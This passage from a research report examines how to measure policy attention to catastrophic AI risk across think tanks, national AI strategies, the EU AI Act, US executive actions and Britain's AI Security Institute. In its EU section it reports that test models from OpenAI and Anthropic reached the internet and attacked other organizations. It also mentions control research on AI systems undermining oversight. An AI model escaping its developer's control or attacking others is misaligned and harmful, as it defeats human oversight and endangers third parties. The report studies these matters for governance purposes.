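The Senate figures are therefore the more reliable comparison. Five senators were among the 14 members with safety concerns in January, and Amram's count is more than eight times as high. The looser criteria must explain part of that increase, but the reaction in September makes it very unlikely that they explain all of it. The January figure is still useful as a record of what members had said by then, but it is no longer a reasonable estimate of how many take the risk seriously.

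## Think-tank publications and policy staff

Think tanks supply many of the reports that legislators and officials rely on. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When US government bodies cited policy documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organizations.

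No study appears to have measured what share of think tanks' AI work concerns catastrophic risk. The closest evidence is two classifications of policy proposals and a few rough headcounts.

### Proposals for the US AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to turn them into a searchable database. As IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) explains, its staff identified 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. They extracted 4,784 recommendations and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. These are the eight topics that the post describes in detail:

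| Topic | Recommendations | Percentage of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 23.6% |
| Security | 721 | 15.1% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 13.8% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 12.6% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 9.9% |
| Basic science | 462 | 9.7% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4.1% |
| Open source | 156 | 3.3% |

Catastrophic risk is not one of the topics. The security topic includes protecting model weights from theft, which arguably meets the middle definition, but it also includes using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure software. "Evidence of risks" covers both tests of frontier models and systems for reporting ordinary malfunctions. Together, the two topics roughly match the broad definition. A recommendation can have both tags, so between 15.1% and 27.7% of recommendations have at least one.

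The share under the middle definition is probably much lower. Finding it would mean reading up to 1,326 recommendations, plus any on catastrophe that have other tags, such as "standards & regulation". The security count of 721 needs checking because it is the same as the number of organizations, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Think tanks focused more on security and export controls than other organizations did, so security probably made up more than 15.1% of their recommendations. Frontier model developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks.

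Counting recommendations gives more weight to organizations that made more of them. The average organization made between six and seven. Counting submissions would have been worse, because individuals sent about 93% of them, and about 95% of those individual submissions concerned copyright, many of them its effect on artists.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified the same submissions by outlook instead of topic. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, discarded 485 submissions without meaningful policy content and gave each of the others two of six labels. One label, "Safety Advocate", is for people who prioritize "minimizing long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI". That is close to the middle definition, but the model's instructions also list typical phrases as clues, and some, such as "AI safety" and "robust safeguards", are much broader. "Containment"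 is listed as a clue for both safety advocates and national security hawks, who might mean containing China.

Requiring two labels also distorts the count. A submission that deals only with loss of control must still get a second label, and one that mentions safety in passing might get "Safety Advocate" as its second. No label can make up more than half of all labels, even if it applies to every submission. The share of submissions with "Safety Advocate" as their first label would be a better measure of priorities. That share would still be uncertain, because Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on only about 85% of the outlook labels in a test, and the remaining 15% could easily exceed the share of safety advocates.

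The study can't isolate think tanks either, because it groups them under "civil society" with individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. The researchers found little advocacy for safety among technology companies, with Anthropic a notable exception.

### Which institutions and publications to include

There is no standard list of think tanks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked AI policy papers from 36 organizations. It grouped think tanks with university centers and policy schools, and listed civil society groups such as Amnesty International separately. It counted the Future of Privacy Forum as a civil society group, although the forum's breakdown of state bills is as detailed as any think tank's.

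The boundary is also blurred in Brussels. European decision-makers can turn to the European Parliament's research service, private consultants and the Joint Research Centre, which employs about 2,800 people, according to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Office of the High Commissioner for Strategy and Planning, 2026). Counting only independent think tanks would miss much of the policy research that officials read.

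Overton, a commercial database, avoids the problem by including almost everyone. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) quotes Overton's definition of policy documents as those "written primarily for or by policymakers" and published by a policy-focused source. The definition covers governments, think tanks, advocacy groups and international organizations, so a researcher would still have to select the think tanks. Like AGORA, Overton keeps growing, which can create false trends. Kim and colleagues, studying political polarization, checked for this by removing all citations involving newly added organizations, and their trend stayed nearly the same.

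Once the list is fixed, a researcher can classify either whole institutions or individual papers. Classifying institutions is faster and works fairly well for specialized ones. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, put much of its effort into how companies manage the risks of frontier AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For instance, its researchers developed ways for outsiders to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

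The method fails for general think tanks. The *Artificial Intelligence* topic page of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists commentaries from December 2025 on the Pentagon's evaluation of AI, state AI laws, naval forces and the protection of subsea cables. No single label fits all four, and the last two may not belong in a corpus of AI papers. Requiring AI to be a paper's main subject would be safer than accepting everything on a topic page.

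Funding can affect how institutions describe their work. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the community concerned with extreme AI risk has close ties to major donors and shares many interests with the AI ethics community, including privacy, manipulation and independent audits. An institute could therefore present the same auditing project as AI ethics to one funder and as AI safety to another. Institutes plausibly have an incentive to do this, but there is little evidence about how often they do. Coders can guard against such relabeling by classifying a paper by its analysis and recommendations and ignoring its title, series name and acknowledgments.

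Reading lists are useful for finding institutions but not for estimating a share, because their compilers chose what to include. The European Parliament Think Tank's *Artificial intelligence [What Think Tanks are thinking]* (2024) links to recent AI reports from major think tanks around the world. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026) catalogs 103 documents, mostly from governments and international bodies, and argues that global discussion has moved from catastrophic risk to access to AI. Nine of its 65 annotated entries (14%) are in a section on international summits and safety science. But that section includes the OECD's general AI principles and the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which is mostly about spreading AI and its benefits. The foundation may be right about the shift, but it drew that conclusion from its reading of selected documents, not from a count.

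### How many people work on AI safety policy

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* offered a guess of around 60 people in early 2022. It included those who worked on AI governance because of concern about AI's very long-term effects. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead estimates the number of full-time equivalents at AI safety organizations, so that two half-time employees count as one:

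| Year | Non-technical work, such as governance | Technical research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 2025 | 500 | 600 | 1,100 |

The 2025 figure for non-technical work covers 49 organizations. For each one, the author looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they called "an intuitive guess".

The table shows a fivefold increase in non-technical staff over three years, but part of the increase comes from a longer list of organizations. The trend fitted to the newer list is growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a total of 500 people in 2025 would mean about 230 in 2022, rather than the 100 in the table. The estimate of 230 may be too high, because the newer method assumes that each organization has always had its current number of staff. The true increase was probably between twofold and fivefold.

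The 2025 figures could also be too low. One reader pointed out that revisions had consistently raised the estimates of technical staff for past years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than the estimate. If the same were true of non-technical staff, there would be 750 to 1,000 of them.

The two estimates for 2022 differ partly because one counts people by motive and the other by employer. Both could miss a researcher at a general think tank who writes about AI-assisted pathogens but has no particular interest in the distant future. An employer can also be listed even if few of its staff share that interest. A reader of the 2022 overview objected that very few people at CSET, one of the organizations it named, approached AI from a long-term perspective.

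Staff who split their time cause a similar problem. Suppose a think tank has 40 AI policy staff, and 10 of them spend a quarter of their time on catastrophic risk. The correct number is 2.5 full-time equivalents. Classifying the whole institution gives either 0 or 40, and counting everyone who has ever written on the subject gives 10. Asking staff how they spent the past month would be more accurate, though some would probably describe their work in the terms their funders prefer.

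Calculating a share from these headcounts requires an estimate of everyone who works on AI policy, which neither post gives. Five hundred people would be 10% of a total of 5,000 but only 2.5% of 20,000. The total should include congressional aides and agency officials, most of whom also cover other subjects. Safety staff at AI companies belong in a separate count. Olson (2026) suggested in the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

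### How to estimate the share of publications

A small sample would give a usable estimate of the share of think-tank publications:

1. List the institutions, and write down the rule for including them. Stanford HAI's 36 organizations and the European Parliament's reading list are good starting points.
2. Collect everything they published in one calendar year with AI as its main subject, and draw 200 publications at random.
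3. Have one person code the main problem that each publication addresses, such as loss of control, mass-casualty misuse, cybersecurity, discrimination, jobs or competition with China. The codes should include "no particular problem" for papers about adopting AI.
4. Have a second person independently code 40 of them, or a fifth.
5. Publish the share with a 95% interval, along with the list of papers in each category.

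At 20 minutes per reading, the coding would take about 80 hours.

Suppose 12 of the 200 papers are about catastrophic risk, a share of 6%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small shares than the usual plus-or-minus formula, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With a share of 6% in a sample of 200 papers, the 95% interval is 3.5% to 10.2%. That is precise enough to rule out a share of 20%, but not to tell 4% from 9%.

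Quadrupling the sample to 800 papers would roughly halve the width of the interval. If the share stayed at 6%, the interval would run from 4.6% to 7.9%. Small samples are especially poor at detecting trends. If next year's sample of 200 had 20 papers on catastrophic risk, the measured share would have risen by four percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 9.3.

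The second coder should get all 12 papers on catastrophic risk and a random 28 of the others, without knowing which are which, because a random 40 would include only two or three of the 12 on average. If the second coder decided that four of the 12 were not about catastrophic risk, the estimate could fall to 4%.

The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for mistakes in the list of institutions or for work that never becomes public, such as a private briefing for a senator's staff or a confidential memo to an agency. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that maps research on the subject without measuring shares, notes that a significant portion of the key work is unpublished and estimates that it captures at most about 70% of the research on many questions.

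Unpublished work biases the share only if it is more common for some subjects than for others. If 30% of the work on every subject were private, the share would still be 6%. If 30% of the work on catastrophic risk were private and all other work were public, the 12 published papers would be part of about 17 pieces of work, and the true share would be 8.4%. Interviews with a few institutions about their private briefings would help a researcher judge which case is more realistic.

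The share of publications on a topic also does not show who reads them. Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cite left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. If think tanks on one side wrote more about catastrophic risk, a change in party control could alter how much of that work reached committees, even if the share of publications stayed the same.

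### Why the share of staff and the share of publications can differ

A few specialized institutes that publish heavily can make the share of publications much larger than the share of staff. In this invented example, three institutes work only on catastrophic risk:

| | AI policy staff | Of whom on catastrophic risk | AI papers | Of which on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialized institutes | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
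| General think tanks | 570 | 12 | 900 | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 42 (7%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

Staff who work on catastrophic risk publish 2.9 papers each, compared with an average of 1.7 for all staff. The general relationship is:

share of papers = share of staff × (papers per person on catastrophic risk / papers per person overall)

The difference comes almost entirely from the three institutes. If a researcher excluded them as advocacy groups, catastrophic risk would account for 2.1% of the remaining staff and 2.2% of the papers. Classifying whole institutions instead of individuals and papers would give 5% of staff and 10% of papers, because it would miss work on catastrophic risk at general think tanks.

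The share of papers can also be lower than the share of staff. If the specialists spent most of their time on private briefings and published only ten papers, the share of papers would fall to 3.3% while the share of staff stayed at 7%. Campaign groups such as ControlAI, whose briefings informed speakers in the House of Lords, may be closer to this case. Staff time measures effort better because it includes meetings and unpublished memos, but publications are easier to check and better show what the wider policy community can read.

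When specialized institutes produce most of the relevant papers, a researcher can get a more precise estimate by sampling their papers separately from those of general think tanks. In the example, a simple random sample of 200 papers would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Drawing 20 papers from the specialized institutes and 180 from the general think tanks would reduce it to about 1.0, because the number of papers from specialized institutes would no longer vary by chance.

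## National AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating AI across the country. Canada published what many consider the first one in 2017. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 95 countries had one by the end of 2025.

Nobody appears to have published a percentage for catastrophic risk across national AI strategies, although these documents seem ideal for comparing countries because each lists a government's own priorities. Existing studies either combine catastrophic risk with other safety concerns or don't cover it.

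### The OECD.AI database

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a large database of AI policies on its OECD.AI website. According to the OECD's guidance for national contact points, governments appoint these officials to submit entries through a survey. OECD analysts also contribute, according to the database's entry about itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025).

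An entry can describe a strategy, a law, a government body or a funding program. It records details such as the policy's start year and whether it is still active. Contact points also choose from 25 policy instruments and answer questions about the budget, any evaluation, and which of the OECD's AI principles the policy addresses.

None of the classification schemes the OECD describes has a category for catastrophic or frontier risk. The policy instruments indicate a policy's form, such as a strategy or a regulation, rather than the problem it addresses. The survey covers "emerging ethical challenges", but its examples group safety and security with fairness and transparency. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a tool for finding policies in the database, sorts policies under six headings: governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, adoption,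 and skills.

The closest match is the "AI Safety" tag. The OECD's entry for Britain's AI Security Institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), has only this tag. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so it clearly meets the middle definition. But the tag's name, like AGORA's safety label, sets no minimum scale of harm.

The institute opened in November 2023, but an OECD analyst did not add this entry until July 2026. Someone who searched for the tag a month earlier could have missed one of the best-known public bodies working on frontier risk.

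The database has also grown, from just over 800 initiatives in February 2023 to about 1,300 in the OECD's July 2025 announcement and 2,297 in the toolkit's documentation. Some of this growth reflects new policies and some reflects better collection. Before releasing the toolkit, OECD staff searched for missing initiatives so that each policy option had examples. None of the toolkit's six headings is about catastrophic risk, so the search probably added mostly initiatives on other subjects, which would tend to lower the share devoted to catastrophic risk.

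The inclusion rule is looser than AGORA's, so a data protection law or a quantum computing program can qualify if it mentions AI. Governments have also submitted old programs under the new heading. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* notes that Italy listed one that began in 1969.

The database is useful for finding out whether a government reports having a particular kind of law or institution. It can't show how a government divides its attention, because contact points choose what to submit, and a small grant and a national strategy each count as one entry. A missing entry is also weak evidence that a policy doesn't exist.

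The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, worked with the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to build a dashboard from these documents. A program sorted the documents by topic, and users can filter them by country and year. Yelizarova (2022) warns in *Global AI Policy* that a country without a bubble on the map may still have relevant documents that the OECD database lacks. The dashboard is now mainly of historical interest because its documents were downloaded in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

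### African strategies and speeches

The most relevant study of strategies is Iluobe and Selvan's analysis of African policy in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (July 2026). They read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union.

The researchers judged each strategy's tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They also classified each government's public statements by their overall approach. "Development champions" paid little attention to risk, "governance advocates" stressed ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combined ambitious development plans with substantial discussion of risk.

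All 13 strategies got a high rating for their emphasis on development. The safety ratings varied much more:

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
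| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin | Low | Not included |
| Egypt | Low | Not included |
| Mauritania | Low | Not included |
| Senegal | Low | Not included |
| Uganda | Not included | Low |

Six of the 13 strategies (46%) have a low safety rating. Of the nine countries that appear in both columns, four scored lower in their public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. Ethiopia has the largest gap. Its strategy discusses safety in some depth, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Studying only strategies would therefore make some governments seem more concerned about safety than studying their public statements would.

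In these ratings, "safety" includes ethics and ordinary risk management, so they don't measure attention to catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety concerns near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term problems, including the concentration of power, the weakening of democracy, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan found that governments wrote overwhelmingly about near-term problems, but the ratings don't separate the two kinds. Nigeria's high rating, for example, partly reflects a formal framework for assessing risks, which doesn't necessarily cover loss of control.

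The study therefore describes how much attention long-term risk gets but gives no figure for it. Its results section calls such risks "largely absent", while its conclusion suggests that they get "no attention at all". The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with Kenya's strategy, which identifies the power of technology platforms as a problem.

Even an exact count of structural concerns would not match the middle definition, because it would include dependence on foreign technology and could leave out AI-assisted biological attacks, which neither category mentions. The findings suggest a share close to zero under the narrow definition. Confirming this would require searching the 13 documents for passages on AI escaping human control and having a second reader check the results. Iluobe and Selvan report no test of agreement between coders.

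### Comparisons of more countries

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies, including updated versions from the same country. They first read the strategies to develop a codebook, then reread them to mark each code as present or absent.

| What the strategy contains | Strategies | Percentage of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 | 92% |
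| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

The codebook has several codes for safety, such as "Safe and Responsible AI", but none for catastrophic risk, loss of control or frontier models. Since the codes came from the strategies themselves, the lack of such codes suggests that those subjects were uncommon, but only weakly, because a coder could have placed a paragraph on loss of control under one of the general safety codes.

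The sample also leaves out strategies that aren't in English. Faveri and Bhasin count 11 of these, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in other languages.

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) compares official documents from 11 countries, the European Union and other international bodies. It measures the frequency of ten keywords as a percentage of all words, and concludes that "risks", "safety" and "ethics" are the most important. It also reports that none of the countries' documents addressed artificial general intelligence.

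The keyword percentages are a poor measure of attention to catastrophic risk. None of the ten keywords is specific to it, and "risk" often has an unrelated meaning. The EU AI Act calls products such as hiring software "high-risk AI systems", which helps explain why "risk" makes up 0.885% of its words. The comparison also mixes binding laws with strategies and voluntary principles, so a difference between two countries may only reflect the type of document used for each.

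Some of the percentages are based on very few words. China's nonzero figures are 0.046%, 0.093% and 0.139%, which fit one, two and three occurrences in a text of about 2,160 words. If that is how they arose, one more use of "risk" would have doubled China's score for that word. The finding about artificial general intelligence is more relevant, but it applies only to the documents the researchers selected.

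### Why strategies score low

Most strategies are economic plans, as the counts of research support and national capacity show, and researchers often study them as such. For example, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) grouped countries by how strongly their strategies covered six attributes, such as data management. Even a full page on loss of control would be less than 2% of a 60-page plan for growth.

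Many strategies are also old. Of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 51 (69%) date from 2022 or earlier, before most governments had begun to discuss frontier AI. If all 23 later strategies mentioned frontier risk and none of the earlier ones did, the share for the whole corpus would be only 31%. Counting only each country's latest strategy would better reflect current priorities.

Countries without frontier developers may see little to regulate. Iluobe and Selvan cite a figure that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A law requiring developers to test frontier models might apply to no company in Mauritania, yet a count of strategies gives Mauritania as much weight as China. These countries are still at risk, since a pandemic that began with an AI-assisted attack would cross borders. But their most useful response might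 be to prepare their health systems or join international negotiations, and neither has to appear in an AI strategy.

Limited resources also matter, since a government short of money for hospitals and electricity may reasonably put off work on uncertain risks. Iluobe and Selvan consider this explanation incomplete because some AI harms have already reached African countries. They add that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing kinds of regulation, while risks from advanced AI are harder to turn into specific policy.

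Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies for a single sector, including Canada's military AI strategy, so their corpus omits some relevant plans. They suggest that national security may be rare in their results because many countries cover it in separate documents.

### Britain's plans of 2021 and 2025

Faveri and Bhasin observe that second-generation plans give more weight to safety frameworks, along with computing power, data and talent. One might therefore expect newer strategies to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, but the trend is less straightforward in Britain.

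Britain's 2021 *National AI Strategy* was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, summarizes the strategy's aims, which included helping every region and sector and making the public sector a model for buying and using AI ethically. But the strategy also said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning human-level AI whose goals conflict with people's. That statement meets the narrow definition, although it appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. The Athens finding therefore can't be extended to everything these governments have published.

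Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 focuses on growth and on using AI in public services. Koundouri and colleagues describe the plan as relying on Britain's AI institute to maintain the country's leadership in safety. Support for the institute is relevant under the middle definition, but a coder looking for an explicit warning about loss of control might score the 2021 strategy as 1 and the 2025 plan as 0.

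That would not necessarily mean attention had declined. Between the two documents, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit and opened the institute. A government with a specialized body for a problem may need to discuss that problem less in its general strategy. The later document also had a different purpose, since it was specifically about opportunities.

### From silence to neglect

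A government may give priority to a subject that its AI strategy does not appear to mention. Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum (2022), in *Good AI for Good*, searched ten AI strategies and guidelines, including those of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, for words related to the United Nations' development goals. They found no references to gender equality. The Nordic governments pursue gender equality through many other laws and policies, so this result does not show that they neglect it. The search may also have missed relevant passages. Its keywords included "suffragette" but not "women" on its own, so it could have missed a plan to recruit more women into AI courses.

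Coding only a country's national AI strategy can miss its work on catastrophic risk. South Korea published a strategy in 2019 with economic targets for 2030, and someone who coded only that document would have little reason to think that the government worked on loss of control. But South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the country also has a comprehensive AI law and an AI Safety Institute whose mandate includes loss of control. South Korea would score 0 on its 2019 strategy and 1 on its institutions, even under the narrow definition.

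South Korea may be unusual, however. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries by their laws, institutions and other public arrangements instead of relying on their strategies. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing AI systems and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers fraud and disinformation as well as catastrophe and excludes military AI, but it still suggests that many countries lack safeguards as well as language about them in their strategies.

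A national AI strategy's silence on catastrophic risk can be a good guide to government inaction overall but a poor one for the most important countries. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 60 governments act on the risk, but only four of those 10 mention it in their strategies, and none of the 50 inactive governments do. Treating silence as inaction would be right for 50 of the 56 governments that don't mention the risk, but it would miss six of the 10 that act on it.

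| | Mentioned in the strategy | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts on the risk | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Government doesn't act | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 4 | 56 | 60 |

Inferring inaction from silence would be correct for 50 of the 56 silent governments (89%) but wrong for six of the 10 active ones. If those six included most of the countries with frontier developers, the inference would badly understate how much of the world's frontier AI was subject to government oversight.

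A better method is to examine all of a country's relevant documents together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for seven countries and the European Union. A researcher collects each government's laws, strategies, funding programs and guidance up to a fixed date, and links every score to the provision that supports it. The researcher also records where they searched and what evidence was missing, so readers can tell whether a policy is absent because the researcher couldn't find it or because nobody looked for it.

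## Comparing the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Governments use different kinds of documents to deal with the same risks. The European Union regulates frontier models through one law that applies directly in all 27 member states. The United States has a few state laws, many bills that never passed and a growing number of executive actions. Britain relies mostly on a research institute, and China on ministry measures and technical standards.

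Counting documents would therefore make the United States look far more active than Europe. Using AGORA would exaggerate the gap further, because its documents are mostly American and in English. Yet CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026, finds that the EU's law covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

### The EU AI Act as one document or many

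The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has 13 chapters and 113 articles. Chapter V covers general-purpose models. Articles 51 and 52 determine which of these models pose systemic risk, a category that includes some present harms as well as catastrophes. Article 55 sets extra duties for their developers, and Article 90 lets a panel of scientists alert the European Commission to systemic risks. The share of the Act that concerns such models depends on the unit:

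| Unit | Relevant units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Act, if one relevant article is enough | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The whole Act, if systemic risk has to be its main subject | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Chapters | 1 of 13 | 7.7% |
| Articles specifically about systemic risk from these models | 4 of 113 | 3.5% |
| All articles about general-purpose models, including enforcement and fines (51–56, 88–94 and 101) | 14 of 113 | 12.4% |

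The range of 3.5% to 12.4% is the most informative, but it is a poor guide to how demanding the rules are. Article 55 takes up about a page, and most of the detail is in the separate Code of Practice.

The share can also change without any new attention to frontier models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 or August 2028. Most of those rules are in Articles 6 to 27. Leaving out these 22 articles because they don't apply yet raises the lower figure from 3.5% to 4.4%. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time and left the substance of those rules nearly unchanged. On that view, the increase would last only until the postponed rules apply.

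Studies that compare countries can count the same EU law several times. The World Internet Conference credited EU law to France, Germany and Italy, the three member states among its 24 countries, so one law counted three times. Suppose a study covered all 27 member states plus the United States, Britain and China, and only the EU had binding national rules on frontier models. The share of countries with such rules would be 27 of 30, or 90%. If the study treated the EU as one government, the share would be 1 of 4, or 25%.

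### What the EU can enforce

The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as 高 explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a news report for Chinese readers. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and fine them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

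*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) described the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported a few days earlier that the unit enforcing the rules had only 36 people. Not all of their work concerns catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua, the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address are cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

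The first test of the new powers concerns loss of control. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and attacked other organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but a spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. A count of formal investigations would therefore be zero in early December and could be two a month later.

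The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Stanciuc describes a possible counterargument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a model could escape its developer's control before release without breaking the rules that make up the 3.5%. California's SB 53 covers this case more clearly, because it requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

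### American executive action

The US federal government has no general law on frontier AI, but it took several important steps in 2026. The first came after Anthropic decided in April to restrict the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order to require such models to be "proven safe" before release. The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker. As CSIS explains, it created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release.

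The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The government used much stronger powers the same month. On June 12 it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, which called the result a licensing system in practice. A count with equal weights would treat the directive as no more important than the voluntary order. A corpus limited to AI policy might even exclude the directive as trade law.

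On September 29, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments, with the president. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord clearly meets the broad definition of catastrophic risk. Whether it meets the middle definition depends largely on what the standards require the auditors to examine. The accord's title doesn't settle this, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

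The main American strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to remove regulation and win the race with China. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan, many of them about protecting critical infrastructure from hackers and building AI systems that are hard to attack. But the plan also calls for research on controlling AI and for government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, so it would be wrong to score its attention to catastrophic risk as zero.

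The administration also wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal framework. If one federal law replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, the count of frontier laws would fall from three to one, even though coverage would grow from three states to 50. The count would also not show whether the new law was weaker or stronger than the old ones.

### Britain's institute

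Britain had no law specifically about AI in January 2026, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Regulators apply existing laws and nonbinding principles instead. The share of British AI laws devoted to catastrophic risk therefore could not be calculated, although the government had been working on that risk for more than two years.

Most of that work takes place at the AI Security Institute. Its control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, for example by having people review behavior that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. Its alignment team funds research on making systems follow human intentions. Both teams' work fits even the narrow definition. A separate unit in the science department coordinates the government's response to AI risks, and the government commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency.

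The institute's budget and staff would be the best available measure of British attention. The House of Lords Library gives neither, and a total would still need to be broken down by type of work. If the institute had 200 staff, with 50 working on control and alignment and 150 on cyberattacks, biological misuse and similar threats, the number working on catastrophic risk would be 50 under the narrow definition and 200 under the middle one. A researcher could not compare either number directly with the EU's 36, because the European unit enforces a law while the British institute mainly does research and tests models.

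In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In December 2025, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". The government had not published a bill by January 2026.

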